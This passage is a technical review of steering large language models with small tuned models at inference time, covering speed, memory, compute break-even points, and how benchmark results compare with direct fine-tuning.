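Liu and colleagues timed steered models against directly tuned chat models of the same size. They ran the 13B models on one A100 graphics processor (GPU) and the 70B models on five. The times are average seconds per generation:

| Prompt and output, in tokens | 13B tuned | 13B steered | Ratio | 70B tuned | 70B steered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 | 16.35 | 41.55 | 2.54 | 55.73 | 88.17 | 1.58 |
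| 512 and 8 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 2.32 | 1.26 | 1.79 | 1.42 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.45 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 1.63 |

They attribute most of the slowdown to running the models one after another, which adds their times together. But this alone would give ratios of only 2.1 and 1.2 if each model's time were proportional to its number of weights. The small models take longer than their size would predict. In the first row, the 13B model needs 32 milliseconds per token and the two small models add 49, or about 25 each. A 7B model has 54% of the 13B model's weights but takes 77% as long. It has 10% of the 70B model's weights but takes 29% as long.

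An A100 can read the weights of a 7B model, stored at 16 bits each, in about 7 milliseconds, so most of the 25 milliseconds is probably fixed overhead, such as starting each layer's calculations. Better software can reduce this overhead.

Mitchell and colleagues found a similar slowdown at 70B. On questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the directly tuned model produced 9.3 tokens a second, about 1.5 times the steered model's 6.1.

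### Memory

At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes. The 70B model needs 140 GB and the pair another 28 GB, so the total of 168 GB no longer fits on two 80 GB GPUs. A 13B model and the same pair need 54 GB, which fits on one.

Each model also keeps a cache of intermediate values for the text so far, which it would otherwise have to recompute at every step. A small model's cache can be larger than the large model's. Llama 2 70B shares these values within groups of attention heads, the parts of the network that draw information from earlier tokens, so its cache takes only about 0.33 MB per token. Llama 2 7B doesn't share them and needs 0.52 MB. Steering the 70B model with two 7B models therefore raises the total from 0.33 to 1.38 MB per token, or from 1.3 to 5.6 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. A server handling 50 such conversations at once would need about 280 GB for caches, which is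 more than the weights of all three models take up.

Newer small models need less cache. Llama 3.2 1B uses about 0.03 MB per token, so a pair adds roughly half as much cache as Llama 3 8B needs.

With a private model, the cost may depend on how the provider charges. If the interface returns one token per request, the user has to resend the whole text each time. For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the requests add up to about 375,000 input tokens, compared with 500 for a single ordinary request. Discounts for repeated input could reduce the bill, but each token would still require a round trip over the network.

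### Running the models at the same time

The three models process the same text, and none needs another's output until the loop adds their scores, so they can run simultaneously on separate GPUs. The GPUs exchange little data, because each model's scores for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens take up only 64 kB at 16 bits per score.

In a pilot by Liu and colleagues, running the models in parallel took about as long as running a directly tuned model, but used three GPUs instead of one. Parallel execution is faster than sequential execution, but it doesn't necessarily use less total GPU time. For a 512-token answer, a steered 13B model run sequentially on one GPU took 41.55 seconds. Run in parallel, it would use about 49 GPU-seconds if it exactly matched the tuned model's 16.35 seconds.

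Xiao and colleagues share the GPUs more efficiently. They split each layer of the large model across several GPUs (tensor parallelism). The small models run on separate, smaller groups of GPUs, because they gain little from being spread across many. The groups compute their scores independently and combine them just before a token is chosen.

They measured the total time to answer a set of visual mathematics problems on eight A100s, using a 32B model and a 7B pair:

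| Implementation | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Steered, Hugging Face library | 19,133 |
| Steered, vLLM | 578 |
| Steered, vLLM with separate groups for the small models | 501 |
| Directly tuned 32B model, vLLM | 451 |

Most of the 38-fold speed-up that the paper emphasises, from the first row to the third, came with the move to vLLM, which speeds up ordinary models too. Giving the small models their own groups saved a further 13%. The more useful comparison is between the last two rows, where steering took 11% longer, although the pair adds 44% to the number of weights. These are total times, so differences in answer length may also have affected them.

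*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) also computes the models' scores in parallel and describes the added delay as minimal. It uses the offset to make a large model reason at length, so even a small delay per token adds up.

### Letting the small tuned model write ahead

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a smaller one draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. Mitchell and colleagues adapted it to inference-time tuning, with the small tuned model as the drafter:

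1. The small tuned model writes a block of *k* tokens by itself.
2. The large base model and the small base model each read the whole block in one forward pass, which gives their predictions at every position.
3. The usual formula combines these with the small tuned model's predictions from step 1.
4. The program draws a token from the combined distribution at each position, using the same random seed as for the draft.
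5. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch, where the token from the combined distribution takes over.
6. The small tuned model starts a new block from there.

The final text is identical to what the ordinary loop would produce with the same seeds. The method saves time because checking eight tokens takes about as long as generating one. As *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains, generation speed usually depends on how fast the processor can read the weights from memory, and one read is enough to check the whole block.

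The saving depends on how often the drafted tokens are accepted. Standard speculative decoding accepts or rejects each token at random, with probabilities that preserve the target distribution. Its acceptance rate is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the draft and target probabilities. In the three-token example, the small tuned model gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the combined distribution is 0.255, 0.638 and 0.106, so the rate is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.106, or 91%. In the Yo-Yo Ma example the rate is 71%, because the small tuned model does not identify the correct city. Mitchell and colleagues found the same pattern in a real answer, where the two distributions were close at most tokens and far apart at a few.

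Their measurements use Llama 2 70B and a 7B pair, in tokens per second. HH is a set of everyday requests to a chatbot:

| Block length | HH, measured | ELI5, measured | ELI5, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 6.0 | 6.1 | |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 13.2 |

The estimates come from adapting a standard formula. Let *a* be the acceptance rate and *c* the time for a small model's pass divided by the time for the large model's. For ordinary speculative decoding, *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (2026) gives the speed-up as

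(1 − a^(k+1)) / [(1 − a)(kc + 1)].

A steered round also needs a pass through the small base model, so it takes 1 + c + kc instead of 1 + kc. It replaces steps that each took 1 + 2c. It also loses the extra token that ordinary speculative decoding gets when the whole block is accepted, since that would require another pass through the small tuned model. The speed-up becomes

[(1 − a^k) / (1 − a)] · [(1 + 2c) / (1 + c + kc)].

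The 7B model alone produced 28 tokens a second, compared with 9.3 for the 70B model, so *c* is about 0.33. The estimates in the table use this value and an acceptance rate of 91%. Longer blocks stop helping because, at that acceptance rate, going from 8 tokens to 16 doubles the drafting time but lowers the chance that the whole block is accepted from 47% to 22%.

The steered model generates 15.1 tokens a second with drafting, compared with 9.3 for the directly tuned model without it. A fair comparison would let the tuned model use speculative decoding too, and the standard formula then gives it about 17 tokens a second, assuming the same acceptance rate and blocks of 4. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that an acceptance rate of 80% would raise the throughput of Llama 3 70B by 66% at a fixed cost per token. Drafting can therefore remove much of steering's speed disadvantage,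 but it doesn't make a steered model inherently faster than a tuned one.

The gain may also be smaller with newer large models. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Different tokens in a block can need different weights, so checking the block requires reading more weights from memory. In *MoE-Inference-Bench* (2025), the throughput of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model fell steadily as the draft grew longer. The smallest drafter isn't always the fastest. The best of the four tested had 1.7 billion weights, and one with 0.6 billion was over 30% slower. Busy servers may also gain less, because they already spread each reading of the weights across many users.

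*Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) proves that drafting need not slow down decoding from a weighted average of models' probabilities. If a drafter contributes half of the average, at least half of its tokens will be accepted. Inference-time tuning has no such minimum because it multiplies and divides probabilities. A high strength or a poorly matched pair could push the combined distribution so far from the drafter's that most drafted tokens are rejected. Measuring the acceptance rate on real prompts first therefore helps in choosing a block length.

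### Running one small model instead of two

Portable reward tuning replaces the small pair with a single reward model. Chijiwa and colleagues measured the time per token in milliseconds:

| Small and large models | Large base model alone | With a small pair | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 26.0 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 24.4 | 22.7 |

The result in the first row looks too good, even though removing a 7B model should help more than removing a 1B model. The 7B reward model added only 1.8 milliseconds. Reading its 14 GB of weights in that time would require a memory speed of nearly 8 terabytes a second, about four times that of an A100. The large model and the reward model presumably ran at least partly in parallel, so the result may depend on how the team placed the models on the GPUs. The 1.7-millisecond saving in the second row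 is about as large as the variation between runs with the reward model.

The image experiments fit the simple count better. With a batch of 128 images, a large CLIP image network took 5.85 milliseconds alone, 11.73 with a pair of smaller models and 8.89 with a reward model. Memory use was 2.96, 3.79 and 3.38 GB respectively. Replacing the pair with the reward model roughly halved the added time and memory.

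Training a reward model takes somewhat longer than ordinary fine-tuning but needs little extra memory. For one image network, peak memory rose by only 2%, from 20.17 to 20.58 GB, because the base model is frozen and needs no gradients.

A reward model is harder to combine with speculative decoding, because drafting each token takes two small forward passes instead of one. A separate drafter would avoid this, but would require a third model again.

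### Steering only some of the tokens

The offset often doesn't change which token is chosen. On general instructions, for example, Liu and colleagues found that it changed the large base model's top choice at 17.3% of positions. Skipping the small models at the other positions would save most of the added time, but the program has to identify those positions without running the small models. Steering only the opening tokens isn't enough to stop the base model from repeating itself.

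*Nudging* (2024) uses the large base model's uncertainty to decide where to intervene. It compares Llama 2 70B with its chat version on arithmetic problems and finds that they disagree about the top token over 90% of the time when the base model's highest probability is below 0.1. Positions where that probability is below 0.5 include over 80% of the disagreements but make up only about 11% of all positions. At the selected positions, *Nudging* inserts tokens from a small tuned model instead of adding an offset, so it doesn't need a small base model.

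The same threshold could decide when to apply the offset. If the small models ran at 11% of positions, the slowdown for the 70B model in the first timing test would fall from 1.58 times to about 1.06. That estimate is slightly optimistic because the small models would still have to process the skipped tokens to keep their caches up to date. They could process several of these tokens in one pass, which saves time but not arithmetic, so the number of arithmetic operations would fall much less than the time.

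The threshold also misses up to a fifth of the disagreements, and some of those may matter a lot. A base model that has started repeating itself often assigns a very high probability to the next word, so a rule based on uncertainty might never interrupt it. Evaluations of selective steering should therefore check for answers that fail to stop, as well as measure average accuracy. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) also intervenes only where the base model is uncertain, but it uses gradients from a reward model to decide what to change.

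### When direct tuning becomes cheaper

Inference-time tuning saves computation during training but uses more for every token it generates. The break-even point is the number of tokens at which the extra computation equals the amount saved.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two for the forward pass and four to work out how to change the weights. If the training data contains 100 million tokens, counting repeated passes, tuning a 70B model takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and tuning a 7B model takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸, so tuning the smaller model saves about 3.8 × 10¹⁹. Running the pair of 7B models adds 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token served, which uses up the saving after about 1.35 billion tokens.

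For a large model with N weights, small models with M weights each and D training tokens, the general formula is

break-even tokens = 1.5 · (N/M − 1) · D.

The break-even point, as a multiple of the number of training tokens, depends only on the ratio of the models' sizes. A 70B model steered by a 7B pair breaks even at 13.5 times the training tokens, and a 13B model steered by the same pair at only 1.3 times. The served tokens include prompts, because the small models process those too. At 1,000 tokens per request, 1.35 billion tokens is 1.35 million requests, which a popular service might handle in a day but a small research group might never reach.

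Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, make direct tuning cheaper. They leave the large model's weights fixed and train a small set of added weights. The calculation still has to pass forwards and backwards through the whole model, but it skips the gradients for the fixed weights. This reduces the cost from about six operations per weight to four:

| Comparison, with 100 million training tokens | Operations saved in training | Break-even tokens |
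|---|---|---|
| 7B pair or full tuning of 70B | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.35 billion |
| 7B pair or adapters on 70B | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 850 million |
| 7B reward model or full tuning of 70B | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 billion |
| 7B pair or full tuning of 13B | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 130 million |

These figures assume that an operation costs the same in training and in serving. In practice, training uses a GPU's arithmetic capacity much more fully than generating one answer at a time. Liu and colleagues provide enough measurements to compare GPU time instead. On four A100s, training took:

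| Training run | Trivia questions | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Full tuning of 7B | 30 h 11 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Adapters on 13B | 33 h 55 min | 3 h 49 min |
| Adapters on 70B | 459 h 6 min | 39 h 20 min |

For arithmetic, tuning the 7B model instead of putting adapters on the 70B model saved 147 GPU-hours. In the sequential timing test, steering the 70B model added 63 milliseconds per token on five GPUs, or about 0.32 GPU-seconds. At that rate, steering uses up the saving after about 1.7 million tokens, or 3,300 answers of 512 tokens. For trivia, where training took much longer, the saving lasts for about 19 million tokens. Parallel scheduling, drafting and serving many users together would raise these token counts, but operation counts alone underestimate the GPU time a simple implementation of steering would use.

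If someone else has already tuned the small model, the user also saves the compute for training it, and the break-even point against full tuning of the 70B model rises to 1.5 billion tokens. Reusing the pair on a later 70B release saves the same amount of compute again. But if the developer already publishes a suitable tuned version of the large model, the method saves no training compute.

Hardware can matter more than the total cost. Fully tuning a model commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight to hold the weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A 70B model therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, or fourteen 80 GB GPUs, plus memory for the training examples. Liu and colleagues fully tuned the 7B and 13B models on four A100s, but used 256 of Google's TPU chips for the 70B model. With adapters, a group that has four A100s, access to the weights and time for a long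 run can tune the 70B model directly.

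## Measuring how close it comes to real fine-tuning

A fair test compares the steered model with three others. Comparison with the untuned large model shows whether the offset helps at all. Comparison with the small tuned model shows whether the large model contributes anything, since a user could run the small one alone with much less compute. Comparison with the directly tuned large model shows how much accuracy the user gives up by not tuning it. Ideally, both tuned models were trained on the same data with the same method. Otherwise the last comparison also measures the effect of those differences in training.

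Most papers condense the result into one percentage, the gap closed:

gap closed = (steered − untuned large) / (directly tuned large − untuned large).

Suppose tuning raises a large model's score from 20 to 60, and steering the untuned model raises it to 50. Steering has then closed 75% of the gap between the untuned and tuned large models. But this percentage leaves out the small tuned model's own score. If the small model scores 48 alone, steering adds only 2 of the 12 points between the small tuned model and the large tuned one, or 17% of that gap.

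### The first results on factual accuracy

Mitchell and colleagues used the stricter starting point, scoring the small tuned model 0 and the large tuned model 1. They steered the largest Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon base models (65, 70 and 180 billion weights) with pairs of 7B models. The prompts were 256 everyday requests from the HH set and 256 questions from ELI5, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Averaged over the three families and both sets of prompts, steering closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models.

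The Llama 1 part of that average had an easier target. Its tuned versions were the Vicuna models, the largest of which had 33 billion weights, so the top of the scale was a tuned model about half the size of the steered model.

The result also depends on how well GPT-4 spots factual errors, so the team compared its judgments with those of human annotators. They used 100 answers to ELI5 questions from a 40B Falcon chat model. They chose this model because GPT-4 found errors in about half of its answers, which means guessing would have matched GPT-4 about 50% of the time. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any error in 61% of cases. The team reviewed 30 of the disagreements in detail and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

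If that rate holds for all 39 disagreements, GPT-4 was right in about 30 and wrong in about 9. It would then have judged at most about 91 of the 100 answers correctly, and fewer if it and the annotators sometimes made the same mistake. This supports using GPT-4 instead of hurried annotators, but the team settled the disagreements themselves and checked only factual errors, not helpfulness.

### Proxy-tuning on general instructions

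Liu and colleagues measured from the untuned large model, so their headline figure of 88% is not comparable with the 70% for emulated fine-tuning. They steered Llama 2 13B and 70B with the 7B chat model and its base version. These are their scores at 70B, in per cent, with the gap closed calculated from each starting point:

| Test | Untuned 70B | Small tuned 7B | Steered 70B | Directly tuned 70B | Gap closed | Measured from the small tuned model |
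|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | no gap |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | not meaningful |

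The five figures for the share of the gap closed average about 87%, close to the 88.1% that Liu and colleagues report. Arithmetic was well below that average, with steering closing about half the gap. When the gap is measured from the small tuned model's score instead, steering recovered only 9 of 28.8 points.

The 7B chat model closes 76% of the gap by itself when its scores are put through the same formula as the steered model's. Adding the 70B model raises this to 87%. At 13B the figures are 87% and 92%. Most of the headline result therefore reflects how much better a chat model answers questions than a base model does.

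The prompts widen that difference. Liu and colleagues left worked examples out of every prompt because the chat models handled them badly. Base models rely on examples much more, so their low scores partly reflect the prompt. For instance, if a better prompt had raised the untuned 70B model to 25% on GSM8K, the same steered score of 32% would have closed only 26% of the gap.

The 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA also needs careful interpretation. The steered 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned one. It was only 1 point less informative, so extra refusals explain little of the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage what it has learned, while steering leaves that knowledge intact. That may be right, but tuning also changed the weights of the 7B chat model, which still beat the 70B chat model on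 this test. The steered model's advantage could therefore come from something specific to the 7B model's tuning. Whatever the cause, a score above 100% on one test offsets a shortfall on another in an average. Capping this score at 100% lowers the average to 83%.

### Code, trivia and arithmetic

Liu and colleagues made the same comparisons with their specialised 7B models for code, trivia and arithmetic. The code scores give the percentage of problems with at least one working solution in ten attempts. The others are accuracy in per cent:

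| Test | Large model | Untuned large | Small tuned 7B | Steered | Directly tuned large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval, Python functions | 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 |
| CodexEval, Python functions | 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000, data-science code | 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| DS-1000, data-science code | 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| TriviaQA | 13B | 36.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 |
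| TriviaQA | 70B | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K | 13B | 6.6 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K | 70B | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

On code, the steered model scored lower than the small tuned model in three of four cases. In one of those three, the 13B model on CodexEval, steering still closed 71% of the gap to real fine-tuning, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have chosen a model that was slower and less accurate than the small tuned one.

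The table mostly supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion that more general pretraining adds little to a code specialist. A larger model clearly helps if it is also trained on code, since the directly tuned 70B model beats the 7B one by 20.3 points on CodexEval. In the steered model, though, the large model contributes only what it learned in general pretraining. The untuned 13B model is much worse at writing code than the 7B specialist, so its predictions may often steer the specialist away from good code. Adding the large model helped only on CodexEval with the 70B model, which is nearly as good as the specialist there even without tuning.

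The best result in the table is for trivia at 70B, where steering recovered 6.9 of the 7.3 points between the small and large tuned models. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' finding that steering preserves much of a large model's factual knowledge. At 13B, however, steering recovered only 0.1 of 3.7 points. On arithmetic, the steered 70B model scored about halfway between the small tuned model and the directly tuned one.

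### Which tokens change most

Liu and colleagues found that, in arithmetic answers, steering raised the chosen token's probability more to the left of the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, than to the right, where it gives the result (0.131 against 0.056). They take this as evidence that instruction-tuning mostly changes reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. The result fits that view, but the right-hand tokens have less room to rise. After "16 − 3 =", the 13B base model may already give 13 a probability near 1, so the small change could simply reflect its existing ability to subtract.

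On TruthfulQA, the tokens that gained most were words such as "There" (as in "There is no scientific"), "common" ("is a common myth") and "provide" ("I cannot provide"), which clearly reflect style. However, the analysis included only tokens that appeared at least 100 times in the answers. This excludes most names, dates and other specific facts, so the analysis could hardly have detected a gain in knowledge.

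Reinforcement learning for reasoning also changes few tokens. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 50 solutions that a trained version of Qwen2.5 32B had generated for competition problems with greedy decoding. They fed each solution to the untrained version token by token, and its top choice matched the solution's next token at 95.2% of positions. The disagreements mostly involved words that start a check, a correction or a new approach.

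The steered model matched the trained model at 96.4% of positions in the trained model's own text. Steering removed only about a quarter of the disagreements there, though it closed considerably more of the gap in scores. A steered model can be as accurate as a tuned one without writing the same answers, and the share of the gap closed measures only accuracy.

### Transferring long reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have used the method to get large models to work through problems at length, checking their steps and backtracking from mistakes, a skill that is expensive to train into them directly. These tests are the most useful evidence for readers today. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the comparisons between the tested models matter more than their absolute scores.

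Three papers include all the comparisons needed. Ouyang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models with smaller ones from the same family that had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They tested six sets of mathematics problems and averaged 32 attempts per problem. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* calls the method ThinkLogit and uses it to steer Qwen2.5 32B with a 1.5B model trained on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its scores average eight attempts per problem in mathematics, science and code. Xiao and colleagues steered 32B and 72B models on five sets of problems with images. The rows for their work use VL-Rethinker 7B because it is the only one of their three small tuned models with directly trained 32B and 72B counterparts in the comparison.

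The scores are averages over each paper's tests, in per cent. The last column measures the gap from whichever single model scored higher, the untuned large one or the small tuned one:

| Tests | Large model, small pair | Untuned large | Small tuned | Steered | Directly tuned large | Gap closed | Gap closed from the better single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14B, 7B | 43.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 85% | 42% |
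| Mathematics | 32B, 7B | 45.3 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 62% | 35% |
| Mathematics | 32B, 14B | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 81% | 51% |
| Mathematics, science, code | 32B, 1.5B | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 | 30% | 30% |
| Problems with images | 32B, 7B | 56.8 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 93% | 93% |
| Problems with images | 72B, 7B | 57.6 | 53.1 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 45% | 45% |

In every row, the steered model beats both single models on average, whereas in the classification tests by Xie and colleagues, plain proxy-tuning never beat the small tuned model. The steered model gains 1.1 to 7.5 points over the better single model, but in five of the six rows this is about half or less of what direct tuning would add to that model.

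The exception, 93%, is less impressive than it looks because direct training improved the 32B model by only 1.8 points on average, so a small change in any score would change the percentage a lot. On one of the five tests, steering gained 3.1 points and direct training gained 1.4, so steering closed 221% of the gap. At 72B, direct training gained 4.9 points, and the overall figure fell to 45%.

In mathematics, a directly trained 14B model averaged 53.5%, close to the 53.7% of the 32B model steered by a 7B pair, with less than a third of the total weights to run. Training a 14B model costs more than training a 7B one, but the 14B model could be cheaper overall if it is used heavily.

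Steering falls furthest short on the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, the 32B model steered by a 14B pair scored 18.3%. The trained 14B model scored 14.4% and the trained 32B model 27.6%, so steering recovered 3.9 of the 13.2 points between them. On MATH500, which is easier, it recovered 2.5 of 3.1 points. ThinkLogit scored 22.5% on the same AIME, compared with 45.8% for the directly tuned model.

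### Choosing the comparison

The share of the gap a method closes depends on which tuned model the paper chooses as the target. ThinkLogit closes 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, which was trained on about 1,000 examples, but only 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on about 800,000. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the fairer target because ThinkLogit's small model had the same kind of training.

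Relative gains can also mislead. ThinkLogit's average relative gain of 21.5% over the untuned model is a gain of 7.5 percentage points. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* reported a relative gain of 26% in its July 2025 version, but that covered only four mathematics sets. In the current version, steering raises the untuned model's score on the 2025 AIME from 8.3% to 19.2%, while the 1.5B model alone scored 18.8%. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, the steered model produced one more correct answer out of 240 than the 1.5B model.

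Some of the most striking results lack scores that would make them easier to interpret. Replacing ThinkLogit's 1.5B pair with a 7B pair raised the 2024 AIME score from 22.5% to 35.8%, but the results for that test omit the 7B model's own score. Ouyang and colleagues used an 8B pair to raise Llama 3.1 70B from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, but they don't report scores for the small tuned model or a directly tuned 70B model. They also raised a 14B model's average on three code tests from 62.1% to 66.5%. Readers need the small tuned model's score to interpret that gain, given what happened with Llama 2 and code.

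Published recovery rates do not always match the scores printed with them, so it is worth recalculating them before comparing papers. *RAST* lists a recovery rate of 84.1% for the 32B model with a 1.5B pair on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, but the rate calculated from the scores beside it is about 33%. Ouyang and colleagues also scored the untuned models once with greedy decoding but sampled from all the others. The untuned 32B model's 3.3% on the 2024 AIME is one correct answer out of 30, so any percentage calculated from it is unstable.

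### Whether small and large models change in the same way

Ouyang and colleagues had trained versions at several sizes, so they could test the assumption that tuning shifts small and large models alike. They computed the offset at each token for pairs of different sizes, using solutions from the trained 32B model, and measured how closely the offsets' directions matched. Recovery was higher where the match was closer. The comparison covers only a few pairs from one model family, but it suggests a useful check for anyone who can tune a medium-sized model. If the offsets from a 1.5B pair and a 7B pair point in different directions, there is little reason to expect the 1.5B pair to suit a 70B model.

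The type of training may matter too. Xiao and colleagues trained two copies of a 2B model on the same spatial problems, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. They then used each copy to steer a 7B model on CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and position in images. The 7B model scored 62.7% without steering. The imitation-trained copy scored higher on its own than the copy trained by reinforcement learning (61.0% against 58.4%), but steering with it lowered the 7B model's score slightly, to 62.5%. Steering with the copy trained by reinforcement learning raised the score to 66.3%, higher than the 63.4% of a 7B model trained directly by imitation.

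We would expect this if the theory's assumption holds better for reinforcement learning than for imitation. But the comparison covers only one pair of training runs, and ThinkLogit's main results come from a small model trained by imitation. It is safer to conclude that the small model's own score doesn't reliably predict how well it will steer.

ThinkLogit's training experiments support the same conclusion. In one, training the small model further on its own correct solutions made it a stronger reasoner alone. But when it guided the 32B model on AMC 23, another school competition, the score was 55.6%, compared with 62.2% before the extra training. Only one of the seven training schemes improved on 62.2%. It taught the small model to prefer correct solutions from either model over wrong ones from the other. That version scored 63.7%, or about five more correct answers out of 320, but did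 slightly worse than plain ThinkLogit on code.

### Where steering fails

Xiao and colleagues tested three small models on five sets of problems with two sizes of large model, for 30 combinations in total. Steering raised the large model's score in 23, made no difference in one and lowered it in six. Three of the six drops were 0.4 points each on MMMU, whose university-level questions depend heavily on subject knowledge. Reinforcement learning had barely changed the small models' own scores on MMMU, so there was little improvement to transfer. The other three drops, all at 72B, were 1.6 to 1.9 points.

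The paper emphasises one result from the same 30 combinations. With OpenVLThinker 7B as the small tuned model, the 32B model's score on MathVision rose from 38.4% to 40.8%, passing the 40.5% of VL-Rethinker 32B, which was trained directly but with a different recipe. The lead is about 9 problems out of 3,040. The same small model lowered the 72B model's MathVision score from 38.1% to 36.2%.

Steering can transfer the habit of checking without the ability to benefit from it, as some failed ThinkLogit answers show. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The steered model correctly worked out that a stack of 21 is a winning position for the player to move, but a few lines later it listed 21 among the losing positions. This error broke the pattern that would have solved the problem, and the model went back to working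 through stacks one at a time until it ran out of space. In another problem, the model lacked the geometric idea it needed and repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing.

Length alone doesn't explain the gains, however. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* also tried two ways to get longer answers with less compute. One replaced the end of the answer with "Wait", and the other put a long worked solution in the prompt. Both produced longer answers but were less accurate than steering, and sometimes less accurate than the unsteered model.

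Steering can also help a large model that already reasons well. Steering R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with a pair of 1.5B models, one from before further reinforcement learning and one from after, raised its score from 45.8% to 47.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 35.0% to 37.9% on the 2025 AIME. The gains are only four and seven more correct answers out of 240 on each test, so they are encouraging but far from conclusive.

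### Several attempts at each problem

The ranking of models can change when users generate several answers and can check which one is right. Tuning often improves a model's first answer but makes its answers more alike, so generating more of them helps less. A steered model might keep more of the untuned model's variety.

In mathematics, Ouyang and colleagues found that a 32B model steered with a 14B pair solved at least as many problems as the directly trained 32B model on all six sets when both had several attempts. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the steered 32B model beat both the untuned and the directly trained model on the first attempt. With more attempts, it did worse than the untuned model but better than the directly trained one. On the 2025 AIME, ThinkLogit solved more problems in four attempts than the untuned model did in 16.

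These results don't settle whether steering preserves variety, but they show that an evaluation should allow as many attempts as the application will. A coding tool that can run 16 candidate programs through automatic tests needs a different comparison from a chatbot that gives one answer.

### A short acceptance test

A practitioner can decide whether to adopt a steered model by testing it on a few hundred prompts from the intended application, excluding any used to train the small model or choose the steering strength.

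1. Run the untuned large model with its best prompt, including worked examples if they help. Run the small tuned model and the steered model on the same questions, with the same length limit and number of attempts.
2. Add the strongest tuned model that fits on the same hardware. If a directly tuned version of the large model exists, or adapters are affordable, include that too. Without one, report the gain in points and make no claim about gap closed.
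3. Score knowledge, multi-step reasoning and format separately. An average over all three can hide a failure in the one that matters.
4. Subtract the better single model's score from the steered model's, and check that the gain isn't chance. If the two models differ on 100 of 500 prompts, the steered model needs a net gain of about 20 prompts, or 4 percentage points.
5. Read about 50 of the steered model's answers, including correct ones. Look for loops, answers that hit the length limit and right answers that follow from wrong working.
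6. Adopt the steered model only if it beats every cheaper option on the skill the application needs, and the gain justifies running three models for every token.
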